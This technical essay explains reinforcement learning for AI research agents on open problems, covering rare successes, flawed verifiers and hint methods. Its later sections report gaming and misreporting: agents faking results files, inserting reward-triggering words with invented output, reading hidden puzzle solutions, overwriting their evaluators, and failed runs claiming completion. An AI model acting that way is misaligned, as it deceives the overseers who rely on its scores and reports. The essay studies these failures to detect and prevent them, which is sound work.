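# Training research agents on mostly failed attempts

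## What a learner gets from mostly failed attempts

A research agent is an AI system, built around a large language model, that works on an open problem in mathematics or science with little human supervision. It proposes an idea, runs code, experiments or proof steps, reads the results, revises, and reports what it found. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight such agents on 100 tasks they built from published papers. A run took 92 steps on average, from the first idea through literature search, execution and analysis to a written report, which the agent then reviewed. The full record of a run is called an attempt, or trajectory.

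Most attempts at open problems fail. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI models one attempt each, with a $300 budget per attempt, at 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two and the other four models resolved none, so two of 340 attempts succeeded. Most attempts failed even in the largest success so far, when OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once in October 2026. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, compare that number with the roughly 4,000 open problems that OpenAI had posed to its model, more than nine in ten of which yielded nothing to release.

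Failed attempts take as much compute as successful ones, and often more, because an agent that finds no answer tends to run until its budget is gone. Training research agents therefore uses a lot of compute on failures, but the agents learn almost nothing from them under the standard training method.

### Learning from a score at the end

That method is reinforcement learning from outcome rewards. It treats the language model as a policy, a probability distribution over what to write or do next given everything so far. The policy makes some attempts, and a verifier (a proof checker, a test suite, a metric or a second model acting as judge) checks whether each one succeeded. Each attempt receives an outcome reward, usually 1 or 0, based only on its final result. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the rewarded ones more probable, and the process repeats.

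The main appeal of this kind of training is that nobody has to write out solutions for the model to copy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model called R1-Zero that was trained without worked examples in this phase. It received only rewards for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The starting figure matters as much as the final one, because it means the model already got about one problem in six right before this training.

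R1-Zero learned through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek had introduced earlier and that many laboratories now use in some variant. GRPO samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same task (16 for R1-Zero) and gives each attempt an advantage, which measures how much better it scored than the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, while $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Leaving out some safeguards, the change to the model's weights $\theta$ is then

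$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{attempt}_i)$$

Moving the weights in the direction of the gradient term makes attempt $i$ more probable under the policy $\pi_\theta$. The advantage determines whether the update moves them that way or the opposite way, and how far. The safeguards cap how much one update can change the probability of any word, and often add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) points out that comparing an attempt only with others at the same task cancels out the task's difficulty, because every attempt in the group faced it.

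If 8 of 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If only one succeeds, its advantage is about +3.87 and each of the fifteen failures has −0.26, so a rare success is strongly reinforced. If none succeeds, every reward and the mean are 0, so every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. The sixteen attempts then produce no update, even if they differed enormously in quality.

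A group in which every attempt fails is called "all-fail" in *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and "zero-hit" in *LatentRevise* (2026). A group in which every attempt succeeds is useless for the same reason. Training on an all-fail group doesn't make the failed attempts less likely either, because it leaves the policy unchanged apart from any effect of the drift penalty.

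### Ten groups out of 625

How often does a group contain something to learn from? Let $p$ be the probability that a single attempt succeeds, and suppose the attempts are independent. All $G$ succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. What remains is the chance of a mixed group:

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

A group of $G$ independent attempts, each succeeding with probability $p$, contains both successes and failures with probability $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* that this probability is largest at $p = 1/2$ and close to $Gp$ when $p$ is small. The approximation holds because $p^G$ is then negligible and $(1-p)^G$ is about $1 - Gp$.

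Suppose a developer runs 10,000 attempts, 16 on each of 625 open problems, with a true success rate of 1 in 1,000. The chance that a group contains a success is $1 - 0.999^{16}$, or 1.6%, so about 10 of the 625 groups will contain one. The 9,840 attempts in the other 615 groups don't change the model. At R1-Zero's starting rate of 15.6%, the same formula would make 93% of groups mixed. The difference is a fair measure of how far research problems are from competition problems for this kind of training. Running more attempts is a poor way to close the gap, because the developer would need 693 per task, about 433,000 in all, to give each task even odds of a mixed group.

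The figure of ten groups is also optimistic, because it assumes that every task is equally hard. If the agent instead solves five of the tasks one time in eight and never solves the other 620, the average is still 1 in 1,000, but the expected number of mixed groups drops to between four and five. The curve of $P(\text{mixed})$ against $p$ bends downwards everywhere, so any uneven spread of success rates with the same average lowers the expected total. Success rates in real records look uneven. When Adamczewski and Bloom gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts with varying budgets, it resolved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, while 172 completed attempts at 56 other conjectures produced nothing.

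Developers most want a model to learn from tasks just beyond its ability, but Xia and colleagues observe that these tasks often give no signal. The compute used for the failed attempts is also lost. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Arena* that groups of attempts that were all wrong dominated the early training of an 8-billion-parameter model. They describe how training systems discard such groups and then generate more attempts to fill the batch.

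A run in this state is also easy to misread. Verma reports one whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was too hard for the model and every group failed. In another, a 32-billion-parameter model training on hard competition mathematics showed zero reward and zero loss on 70% of its steps. Verma's team thought the run was broken and decided to stop it, but it was healthy and learning steadily from its mixed groups. Verma advises logging the share of groups with identical scores, split into all-wrong and all-right, since the average reward shows neither.

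### When the success rate is zero

A low success rate makes this training slow. A rate of zero stops it for good, because only a sampled success can receive a positive advantage. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, put this in a simple model of GRPO in which every attempt is either good or bad. With a perfect verifier and a learning rate $\eta$, the success probability changes over time as

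$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,[\,p(1-p)\,]^{3/2}$$

At $p = 0$ the right-hand side is zero, so $p$ stays at zero. At $p = 0.001$, $p$ grows about 4,000 times more slowly than at $p = 0.5$. This figure is rough because the model in effect assumes very large groups, but the result at $p = 0$ does not depend on that assumption.

A very small $p$ is little better than zero in practice. A language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, so $p$ is never exactly zero on a task with a solution. But if the policy would write the right proof once in a billion attempts, a developer who can run only 10,000 will almost certainly never see it.

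In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a task it never solved, finding the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the tip of one of its ten arms, each ten nodes long. They tried a GRPO variant and three methods meant to cope with sparse rewards by crediting individual steps or encouraging variety. The success rate stayed at zero with all four. On a smaller graph with three arms, where the model started at about 20% success, it learned with all four. One of the methods, VinePPO, rates a step by how often the policy succeeds when it continues from there. On the larger graph no continuation ever succeeded, so VinePPO had no more information to learn from than the GRPO variant.

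The barrier is specific to this route, though. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed in an equal share of graphs with five shorter arms, the unmodified algorithm also learned to solve the hard task. All tasks share one set of weights, so training on one can raise $p$ on another from zero to a positive value.

### What a score of zero can mean

Failed attempts differ greatly, though we have so far treated them all as zeros. What a developer should do with a failed attempt depends on what kind it is.

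Some failed attempts never tested the idea. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that its agent for open mathematical problems had execution errors on three of the ten problems in one run, and such errors carry no information about the mathematics. Running out of budget is a similar kind of failure. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), which tested agents on tasks from scientific software, a Qwen model exhausted its budget on 37.3% of attempts. A Haiku model never exhausted its budget, but its unsuccessful attempts stopped after 7.7 minutes on average, and 74.9% of all its attempts ended no better than the baseline. Both patterns count as low success, but the two models need different remedies.

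Other failed attempts come close to succeeding. Hou and colleagues trained software agents that took around 84 turns per task, and they argue that a failure of that length can be local: the same policy may be able to finish the task if a short stretch in the middle is corrected. The score is still zero for all 84 turns. *ProofCouncil* also produced two answers that failed the task because they were based on a misreading of the question, although they correctly proved an easier result.

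Some successful attempts also get a zero. Adamczewski and Bloom accept only proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They warn that a model may find a correct argument but fail to formalise it, sometimes because Lean's library lacks a standard result that the argument needs. Rejecting a correct attempt is a milder error for a verifier than accepting a wrong one, which is called a false positive.

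Attempts can also score zero because the task is impossible. The benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems asks for mathematical objects that may not exist, and its creators estimate that 10–40% of its problems have no solution of the required form. At that rate, the developer with 625 tasks would use 1,000 to 4,000 of the 10,000 attempts on problems where even a perfect agent would score zero. Adamczewski and Bloom avoid most of this problem by accepting a proof of either the conjecture or its negation.

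The last and most frustrating kind of failed attempt is a valid negative result, in which a sound experiment shows that a hypothesis is false or tests properly for an effect and finds none. For example, an agent might carefully test several times whether a change speeds up a network's training and find no difference. That is good research, but a verifier that rewards only beating a baseline gives it the same zero as a crash. In the experiments of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), experts judged the agents' initial hypotheses cogent and interesting, but the hypotheses turned out false and the agents then struggled to find a new approach. That struggle is a real weakness that training should correct, whereas it is normal in research for a good hypothesis to turn out false. A single score at the end cannot distinguish the two.

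A developer also cannot sort the attempts by reading the agents' own accounts of their work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of ten models in which 641 of 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. Fei and colleagues distinguish 45 patterns of failure and found that a judging model agreed much better with human experts when it could open the code, logs and data than when it read only the transcript (a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.75 against 0.53). Developers can sort failures, but doing so takes nearly as much checking as verifying successes.

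### Cheating the score and giving up

Training on such data can lead to reward hacking or learned helplessness. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. Fei and colleagues mention circular validation, answer leakage, and fitting the output to the grader. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models to train R1-Zero because it had seen policies exploit them. Learned helplessness, a term from psychology, means giving up after trying has made no difference, even where trying would now work.

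Plain GRPO with a 0-or-1 reward does not update on groups in which every attempt fails, so those groups don't teach the model to give up. Changes meant to get a learning signal from them can. Suppose the developer gives an honest "I could not solve this" a reward of 0.01. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, that is ten times the average reward for a real attempt. The size of this reward hardly matters, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In a group with fifteen zeros and one 0.01, the attempt that gave up gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as a lone correct proof would. About 10 groups contain a proof, while in 615 giving up could be the highest-scoring response.

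The same arithmetic applies to any partial credit an agent can collect without making progress. Verma recommends graded rewards as the first fix for tied groups, but adds that they give agents more ways to game the reward.

The simplest thing the developer can do with the 9,840 failed attempts is discard them and train the policy to imitate the ten or so successes, perhaps with solutions from a stronger model added. Another option is to penalise the failures, which makes the policy less likely to repeat them but may also suppress the good steps they contain. Hindsight relabelling replaces a failed attempt's goal with one it did achieve, so a proof of an easier theorem counts as a success at proving that theorem. Process supervision scores the steps as well as the result, often with a process reward model trained for the purpose. All four methods start from the verifier's division of the 10,000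 attempts into successes and failures, and with only ten true successes, a few wrong verdicts are enough to spoil what the policy learns.

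## Check the verifier before training on its verdicts

Suppose the developer's verifier accepts every correct attempt and only 1% of wrong ones. Of the 10,000 attempts, the 10 correct ones all pass, and so do about 100 of the 9,990 wrong ones. The developer sees about 110 successes, of which about 9% are real.

The verifier's precision is the share of accepted attempts that are correct. It depends on the success rate $p$, the verifier's true-positive rate (TPR, the share of correct attempts it accepts), and its false-positive rate (FPR, the share of wrong attempts it accepts).

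$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

The same verifier would have a precision of 99% on a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and 95% at the 15.6% success rate where R1-Zero started. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, its false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.1% for half of the accepted attempts to be correct. For nine in ten to be correct, it could accept only about one in every 9,000 wrong attempts.

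The errors also change which groups the policy learns from. With a perfect verifier, about 10 of the 625 groups contained an accepted attempt. With the faulty one, about 101 do, and in about 91 of those every accepted attempt is wrong. If a group has only one accepted attempt, that attempt gets an advantage of +3.87 whether it is right or wrong. A developer who logs the share of all-fail groups, as Verma advises, would see 84% instead of 98% and might mistake the lower figure for an improvement.

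### Why theory predicts learning anyway

These numbers look hopeless, yet a mathematical model of GRPO predicts that the policy will learn from them. Rad and colleagues extend their equation for a perfect verifier to one that makes mistakes, and find that the direction of learning depends only on the sign of a statistic called Youden's J:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

A perfect verifier has $J = 1$, one that accepts right and wrong attempts equally often has $J = 0$, and one that prefers wrong attempts has a negative $J$. The reason $J$ matters is simple. A correct attempt earns an average reward equal to the TPR and a wrong one an average reward equal to the FPR, so the gap between them is $J$. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$, which makes the gap in advantage $J/\sigma$. The success probability then changes as

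$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,[\,p(1-p)\,]^{2}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}, \qquad q = \text{FPR} + Jp$$

where $q$ is the share of attempts that the verifier accepts. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so $p$ rises whenever $J$ does better than zero. In the example $J$ is 0.99.

In this model, training still favors correct attempts despite a hundred false successes and only ten real ones, because the verifier's errors are independent of each other. Each wrong attempt has a 1% chance of passing, so if the policy repeats the same wrong idea a hundred times, the verifier rejects it about ninety-nine times. A wrong attempt scores 0.01 on average, slightly below the overall mean of 0.011, while a correct one scores 1. Training therefore makes wrong attempts slightly less likely and correct ones much more likely.

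Even so, the errors slow growth more than you would expect from a $J$ of 0.99. They raise $\sigma$ from 0.032 to 0.104, which makes the growth rate in the equation 3.3 times lower than with a perfect verifier. The outcome of a real run with ten true successes per round also depends heavily on luck.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by randomly flipping verdicts while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python. The model solved about 12.8% of unseen problems before training. After 1,410 steps it solved 20.8% with correct verdicts, 18.6% at $J = 0.7$, 13.4% at $J = 0$ and 0.16% at $J = -0.1$. At $J = 0.3$, it solved 16.0% when the verifier rejected 70% of correct programs and 14.6% when it accepted 70% of wrong ones. In theory, noise slows learning without changing where the model ends up as long as $J$ is positive, but these runs were too short to confirm that. The theoretical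 guarantee no longer holds if training penalizes drifting from the starting model, because the policy then settles at a point that depends on $J$.

### A trick that always passes

In the model, the verifier accepts each wrong attempt with the same probability, independently of the others. Real verifiers are programs or language models, and a program gives the same wrong attempt the same verdict every time.

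Suppose the 1% comes from a single trick. The verifier reads the agent's results file without recomputing anything, and in 100 of the 10,000 attempts the agent fills that file with invented numbers. The verifier accepts all 100 and correctly rejects every other wrong attempt. Its false-positive rate is still 1% and $J$ is still 0.99. The first batch of verdicts could look the same as before. But the trick scores 1 every time, just as a correct solution does, and the agent starts out ten times as likely to use it as to produce a correct solution.

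Rad and colleagues give equations for a task with several correct solutions that all earn the same reward. The solution with the highest starting probability crowds out the rest, because the policy samples it more often and so reinforces it more often. GRPO rewards depend only on the verifier's verdicts, so the same equations should apply to a trick that the verifier always accepts. If the trick starts at 1% and the correct solution at 0.1%, the correct solution gains almost no probability before the trick takes over. As more of the wrong attempts use the trick, the false-positive rate rises from 1% towards 100% and $J$ falls from 0.99 towards 0.

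This is an inference from the model, since Rad and colleagues do not apply their result to tricks. They also warn that both rates can drift during training and that their equation gives only the direction of learning at each moment. If anything, a factor of ten understates the problem, because a trick that fools a shared verifier may work on all 625 tasks, while a proof of one conjecture rarely proves another.

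### Random errors and exploitable errors

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the damage depends less on how often an error occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. Random errors mostly slow learning. In a study by Lv and colleagues, for example, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, against 75.9% with correct rewards, though a Llama model of similar size collapsed with 30% flipped. False positives that a policy can learn to trigger can stall training or ruin the model, sometimes even when the initial error rate is low. Gupta and Joshi note that there is not yet a theory of such errors comparable to the one for random noise.

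The clearest demonstration uses arithmetic, where the true answer is always available. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to add and subtract strings of decimal numbers, with a verifier that they made faulty in controlled ways. These were the accuracies after 500 steps:

| Fault in the verifier | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
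| None | 85.6% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% |

Under the "python" rule, the model learned to insert the magic word along with code that nobody ran and an invented output. Under the "Certainly" rule, it opened with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly. Training under the "Certainly" rule stalled because every attempt now scored 1, so there were no score differences within a group to learn from.

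Egashira and colleagues rewarded various three-word phrases in a second model and found that two things predicted whether a trigger would do harm. One was how often the model produced it before training, and the other was whether the attempts containing it were better or worse than average by the true verdicts. The phrases "reason step by" and "let me verify" were about equally associated with wrong answers, but the first appeared in 12.8% of early attempts and the second in 5.9%. When the verifier rewarded "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions over and over, and its accuracy fell to 2%. When it rewarded "let me verify", the model stopped using the phrase and accuracy reached 89%.

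The second phrase could die out because the model already solved about one problem in six, and a correct answer earned full reward without the phrase. An agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has almost no such alternative, so a bad habit as common as that phrase would probably persist. When the "python" rule fired only half the time, the model did not exploit it, and training was nearly normal. That result may not carry over to the research agent either. If a trick appeared in 1% of its attempts and worked half the time, 10,000 attempts would produce 50 false successes and 10 real ones.

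The verifier's initial error rate does not predict these outcomes. Accepting a random half of wrong answers gives a $J$ of 0.5 and did little damage, while the "python" rule began with a false-positive rate so low that $J$ was close to 1. Egashira and colleagues also changed the verifier that accepted near misses so that it accepted only those on one side of the true value. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the models ended up worse, apparently because they learned from the one-sided errors to overshoot or undershoot.

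False negatives did much less harm, even in an extreme case where the verifier rejected every answer in English. The Qwen model switched to Chinese and kept learning. The other model got past the language detector by adding repetitive English words. A research agent can tolerate fewer false negatives, because a verifier that rejects half of the correct attempts leaves about five groups to learn from instead of ten.

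Natural verifiers fail in similar ways. Gupta and Joshi describe a run by Zhao and colleagues in which a language model acted as judge and tended to approve answers that opened like careful reasoning. By the end, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In a study by Li and colleagues, training against a judge collapsed in 5 of 10 repetitions, mostly to empty answers. Formal proof checking is far harder to exploit, but Lean only checks that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, not that the statement expresses the problem the mathematician had in mind. An agent can therefore score by proving a badly translated conjecture that is trivially true.

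### A leaky verifier that did little harm

One careful experiment suggests the opposite. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) used a verifier with natural faults instead of planted ones, and fixed the main hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the data. The training set was 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, a public benchmark with about three tests per task. A later extension adds roughly a hundred more tests per task, and about 15% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the added ones. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model in five runs with the original tests as the reward and five with the extra tests instead.

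The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on tasks outside the training set, the model trained on the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher. The upper bound on that difference was 0.75, well below the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. The share of false successes did not grow over 400 steps, or over 800 steps in two other models, although the result for one of them can't rule out a modest rise. Zhang found the same kinds of wrong output in samples taken before training, which suggests that the weak tests rewarded mistakes the models already made rather than introducing new ones.

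The result is compatible with the collapses in arithmetic, because no single trick could exploit these errors across tasks. A wrong program that passes the three tests for one task is useless on the next. On the task with the largest persistent leak, the 55 wrong programs that Zhang confirmed were all different.

The other protection was a good supply of real successes. About half of the attempts in the main model's training passed the stricter tests. Only 12% of the groups with an accepted attempt had no real success among those accepted, compared with 90% in the research example. The closest match to that example in Zhang's data is the set of tasks on which every accepted program in an initial sample was wrong. Only 15% of the mixed-reward groups on those tasks contained a real success. The study is therefore good evidence that scattered errors do little harm when real successes are common,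 but it doesn't show that the same is true for an agent that almost never succeeds.

### Harder tasks bring more hacking

Harder tasks make honest success rarer, and they also seem to make models more likely to cheat. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on standard and hard versions of multi-step jobs such as cleaning data or searching logs. The hard version needed about twice as many tool calls to finish honestly (a median of 23 against 12) but offered the same shortcuts. The rate of exploits rose in all 13 models, from 13.9% to 22.3% in DeepSeek's R1-Zero and from zero to 1.8% in Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example. Chance could explain any one of the smallest increases, but not a rise in all 13 models.

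The type of difficulty also mattered. When Thaman linked steps into longer chains, the agents could check their own work until the fifth step, the first one graded on hidden data, where exploits became much more common. Thaman interprets this to mean that shortcuts become more attractive once an agent can no longer tell whether honest work will pass, as is usual in research.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues found the same trend in puzzles (*Hack-Verifiable Environments*, 2026). They hid the solution and some buggy game code in a file system that five models could access, so that software could detect every use of either. They made Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle harder in five stages. For most models and games, cheating increased with each stage, though the individual rates are rough because each setting had only ten runs. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but did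 not end it. In a separate test of ten consecutive Wordle games, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

Both of those studies tested finished models. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied 325 training runs on programming problems whose graders had known loopholes. They recorded when cheating first appeared in at least half of the attempts. Runs with a higher rate of cheating before training did not always reach that point sooner. Ordering the problems from easy to hard, a common practice, led to earlier cheating than many of the alternatives did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems come last, when correct attempts are rare and compete only weakly with cheats the policy has already found.

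More attempts per problem also made the takeover happen earlier. A developer may want larger groups to catch rare successes, but larger groups catch rare tricks just as well. A trick that appears once in 1,000 attempts turns up in 1.6% of groups of 16 and in 6.2% of groups of 64. Developers can partly control the timing by changing the order of the tasks. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to a few small runs and used it to choose four orderings. In real training, these delayed the takeover by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orderings.

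When honest reward is scarce, a policy can also retry an exploit that failed before. Wu and Tang, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, let a policy overwrite its own evaluator. Its first attempts failed and it returned to honest work, but it later tried again and succeeded, most readily when honest reward was scarce.

### How to audit a verifier

A developer can find out most of this before the first training step. They can start by running the current policy on the real training tasks and collecting the attempts that the verifier accepts, of which there are 110 in the example. Suppose an expert checks a random 50 of these and finds that 5 are correct. The estimated precision is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 22%, which is more than enough reason to stop the run. Multiplying the precision by the share of attempts accepted (1.1%) gives a rough estimate of the true success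 rate.

Testing the verifier on a set of labelled answers is a poor substitute. To show that it accepts fewer than one wrong attempt in 9,000, the developer would need to test it on about 27,000 wrong attempts and see it accept none. The developer should put the rates from such a test into the precision formula with the agent's actual success rate.

The expert needs to see the code, files and logs as well as the final answer. A stricter automatic check should not replace the expert. Zhang examined 2,821 programs that had passed the weak tests but failed the stricter ones. Only 48% were definitely wrong, and many of the others had failed because of faults in the stricter tests.

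Some rejected attempts are also worth checking. When Thaman audited an automatic detector of exploits, he read 50 runs that it had flagged and 50 that it had not, and found three false alarms and no missed exploits. Nearly everything a research agent produces is wrong, so a sample of 50 rejections would almost certainly contain no correct attempt, even if the verifier rejected half of all correct attempts. But the rejections are trustworthy for the same reason, which is part of the case for training only on refuted answers.

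The developer should next sort the false successes by cause. Unrelated mistakes will probably slow learning, but a trick that recurs often can dominate what the agent learns, so the developer should fix it before training. Repairs often take little work. In Zhang's experiment, 18 of the 250 test suites accounted for about half of the false successes. Thaman cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs with measures such as restricting which files the agent could read and protecting the grader, with no significant loss in legitimate performance.

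A second, slower verifier can help catch the remaining false successes. It only has to examine the 110 accepted attempts, so it can use many times more compute per attempt than the first. If it also accepted 1% of wrong attempts, and its mistakes were independent of the first verifier's, about one false success would survive and precision would rise to 91%. But two language models are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models used as judges carried about as much information as two independent votes.

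A verifier needs repeated audits because training changes the attempts it judges. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. They also report that the false-positive rate of a verifier without access to reference answers rose from 32% to 83% as the model it was judging became stronger. Waiting until the end to check again is too late to save the run. In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, the verifier that accepted near misses went from accepting some wrong answers to accepting nearly all of them within about 50 of the 500 steps. A check every few dozen steps would catch a change that fast. An unexplained jump in training reward might also reveal it, if there is no matching gain on tasks scored by a more trusted method. Scores for individual steps within an attempt also need repeated checks, because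 a policy can learn to game them. The need is even greater for automated researchers that can edit their own graders.

If a trusted verifier exists but is too expensive to use at every training step, the developer can also use it for some steps. Egashira and colleagues found that using it on one step in ten undid most of the damage from the "Certainly" rule. The model still said "Certainly", but it also learned to give correct answers. Under the "python" rule, using the trusted verifier on one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required using the verifier on every second step.

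## Obtain some successes on tasks that always fail

Finding a first success by running more attempts takes a lot of compute, so developers usually try to raise the success rate instead. If a hint raises it from 0.001 to 0.2, the share of 16-attempt groups with both successes and failures rises from 1.6% to 97%, or from about 10 of the 625 groups to about 607. Much weaker help that raised the rate only to 0.02 would still produce about 173 mixed groups.

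The help can be a hint from a second model, a few steps that a stronger agent takes during the attempt, a lesson drawn from earlier failures, or a second try in which the agent can see its first. In every case, the hard part is getting the agent to succeed later without the help.

### Hints from a second model

Xia and colleagues train the model that writes the hints alongside the agent that uses them. When all eight attempts at a mathematics question fail, the hint writer receives the question, one failed attempt and a reference solution, and writes four hints. The agent makes eight new attempts with each hint, and the group made with the best hint replaces the all-fail group in training. They also train the hint writer with GRPO. Its reward is highest when about half of the hinted attempts succeed, and it falls the more those successes depend on the hint. Hints that reveal the answer or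 a key intermediate result are penalized.

One problem was to find the path traced by the intersection of two moving lines. The hint writer's 18-word hint suggested expressing the intersection in terms of a parameter and then eliminating it, and 13% of attempts succeeded. A hint writer trained without the dependence term wrote a 108-word hint that set up the coordinates and equations, and 38% succeeded. With groups of 16 attempts, about 89% of groups would contain both successes and failures at the lower rate, and nearly all would at the higher rate. The longer hint therefore adds little signal, and it does work that the agent was supposed to learn to do.

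The models get no hints at test time. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 44.2% on six mathematics benchmarks after this training, compared with 41.1% after plain GRPO, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 24.6%, compared with 21.9%. Removing the dependence term lowered the averages by 1.5 and 0.9 points, respectively. The gains are modest, and Xia and colleagues chose each model's best checkpoint by its benchmark scores, so I would not rely on differences of a point.

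Training steps took 2.6 times as long as with plain GRPO for Qwen and 3.8 times as long for Llama, which failed more often. With four hints and 16 attempts per hint, the developer in our example would run 39,360 extra attempts on the 615 failed groups. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a variant that needs less compute, in which the hints are compressed versions of the reference solution at several strengths. The developer uses them only on questions where a small trial group gives no signal.

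Hints can also produce examples for another model to imitate. In *RS-Claw-Evolution*, Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model attempt 12 training tasks in satellite data analysis. They then gave the model its failed attempts and reference code, and asked it to write a hint. The hint covered goals, data dependencies and likely errors, but not the sequence of tools to call. Over 100 attempts per task, the average success rate rose from 23.5% to 69.3%. On two tasks that the model had never solved, the success rates rose to 57% and 52%.

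Ouyang and colleagues removed the hints and trained smaller models to imitate the successful attempts, except for the original model's mistakes. A 4-billion-parameter model improved from 31.8% to 41.5% on 176 unseen tasks. They did not train a comparison model on successes obtained without hints, so the experiment shows that hints produce more training data, but not whether that data is as good.

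All of these hints come from a reference solution, which open problems don't have. A developer could train with hints on recently solved problems and hope that the skill carries over to unsolved ones.

### Success that depends on the hint

After an agent succeeds with a hint, the developer must decide whether to keep the hint in the input when updating the model. Xia and colleagues keep it. The agent then learns what to do when it has a hint, and any improvement without one is a side effect. *Beacon* (2026), a method for agents that reason about images, removes the hint. This trains the model directly on the original question, but the successful attempt may use a fact available only from the hint. The model can then learn to assert such facts and build a plausible argument around them.

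Xia and colleagues measure dependence with a quantity called hint reliance. For an attempt $\tau$ at question $q$ with hint $h$, it is

$$\rho = \ln \pi_\theta(\tau \mid q, h) - \ln \pi_\theta(\tau \mid q)$$

If the agent would have been about as likely to produce the same attempt without the hint, $\rho$ is near zero. The average over correct hinted attempts is

$$\bar\rho = \ln\frac{p_h}{p} + D_{\text{KL}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \ge p_h\, e^{-\bar\rho}$$

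where $p_h$ and $p$ are the success rates with and without the hint. The term $D_{\text{KL}}$ is never negative, and it grows as the hint leads the agent to correct solutions that differ from those it would find alone. A hint that raises success from 0.001 to 0.2 has an average reliance of at least $\ln 200$, or 5.3, however well someone writes it.

The inequality is useful as a check during training, but it does not predict what training will do, because it describes one policy at one moment. If hinted success has risen to 80% and average reliance has fallen to 3, success without the hint must be at least 4%. This guarantee does not apply to the reward that Xia and colleagues use, because they divide reliance by the length of the attempt. In their runs, reliance climbed steadily without the dependence term and stayed low with it.

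Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested for dependence more directly in *POPE*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 256 problems that it had failed in 128 attempts each. Half of the training inputs included the opening of a human-written solution, usually the shortest opening that produced a success, and half did not. Then they changed one instruction, telling the model to continue from the partial solution without restating or reworking any of it. With this change, the model succeeded more often with the opening but less often without it. They think that reworking the given steps brings the model to points in the reasoning that it could also reach alone, so what it learns there remains useful without the opening.

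With the original instruction, the trained model solved 15.5% of the problems in a single unaided attempt, against 13.6% after plain reinforcement learning. The gap was wider when the models had 16 attempts at each problem, with 42.5% solved at least once against 32.9%. The openings made a much larger difference when 1,000 easy problems were added, as single-attempt success was 14.0% with the openings and 2.2% without them. This complicates the result from the star-shaped graphs, where adding easier tasks made training work. Those easier tasks were smaller versions of the same task, whereas Qu and colleagues found that an unrelated easy problem slowed learning on a hard one.

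When the model was instead trained to imitate the full human solutions, it scored 2.0% on the hard problems, and its score on the AIME 2025 competition fell from 48.1% to 33.9%. A solution can evidently be useful as a hint even when training the model to imitate it works poorly.

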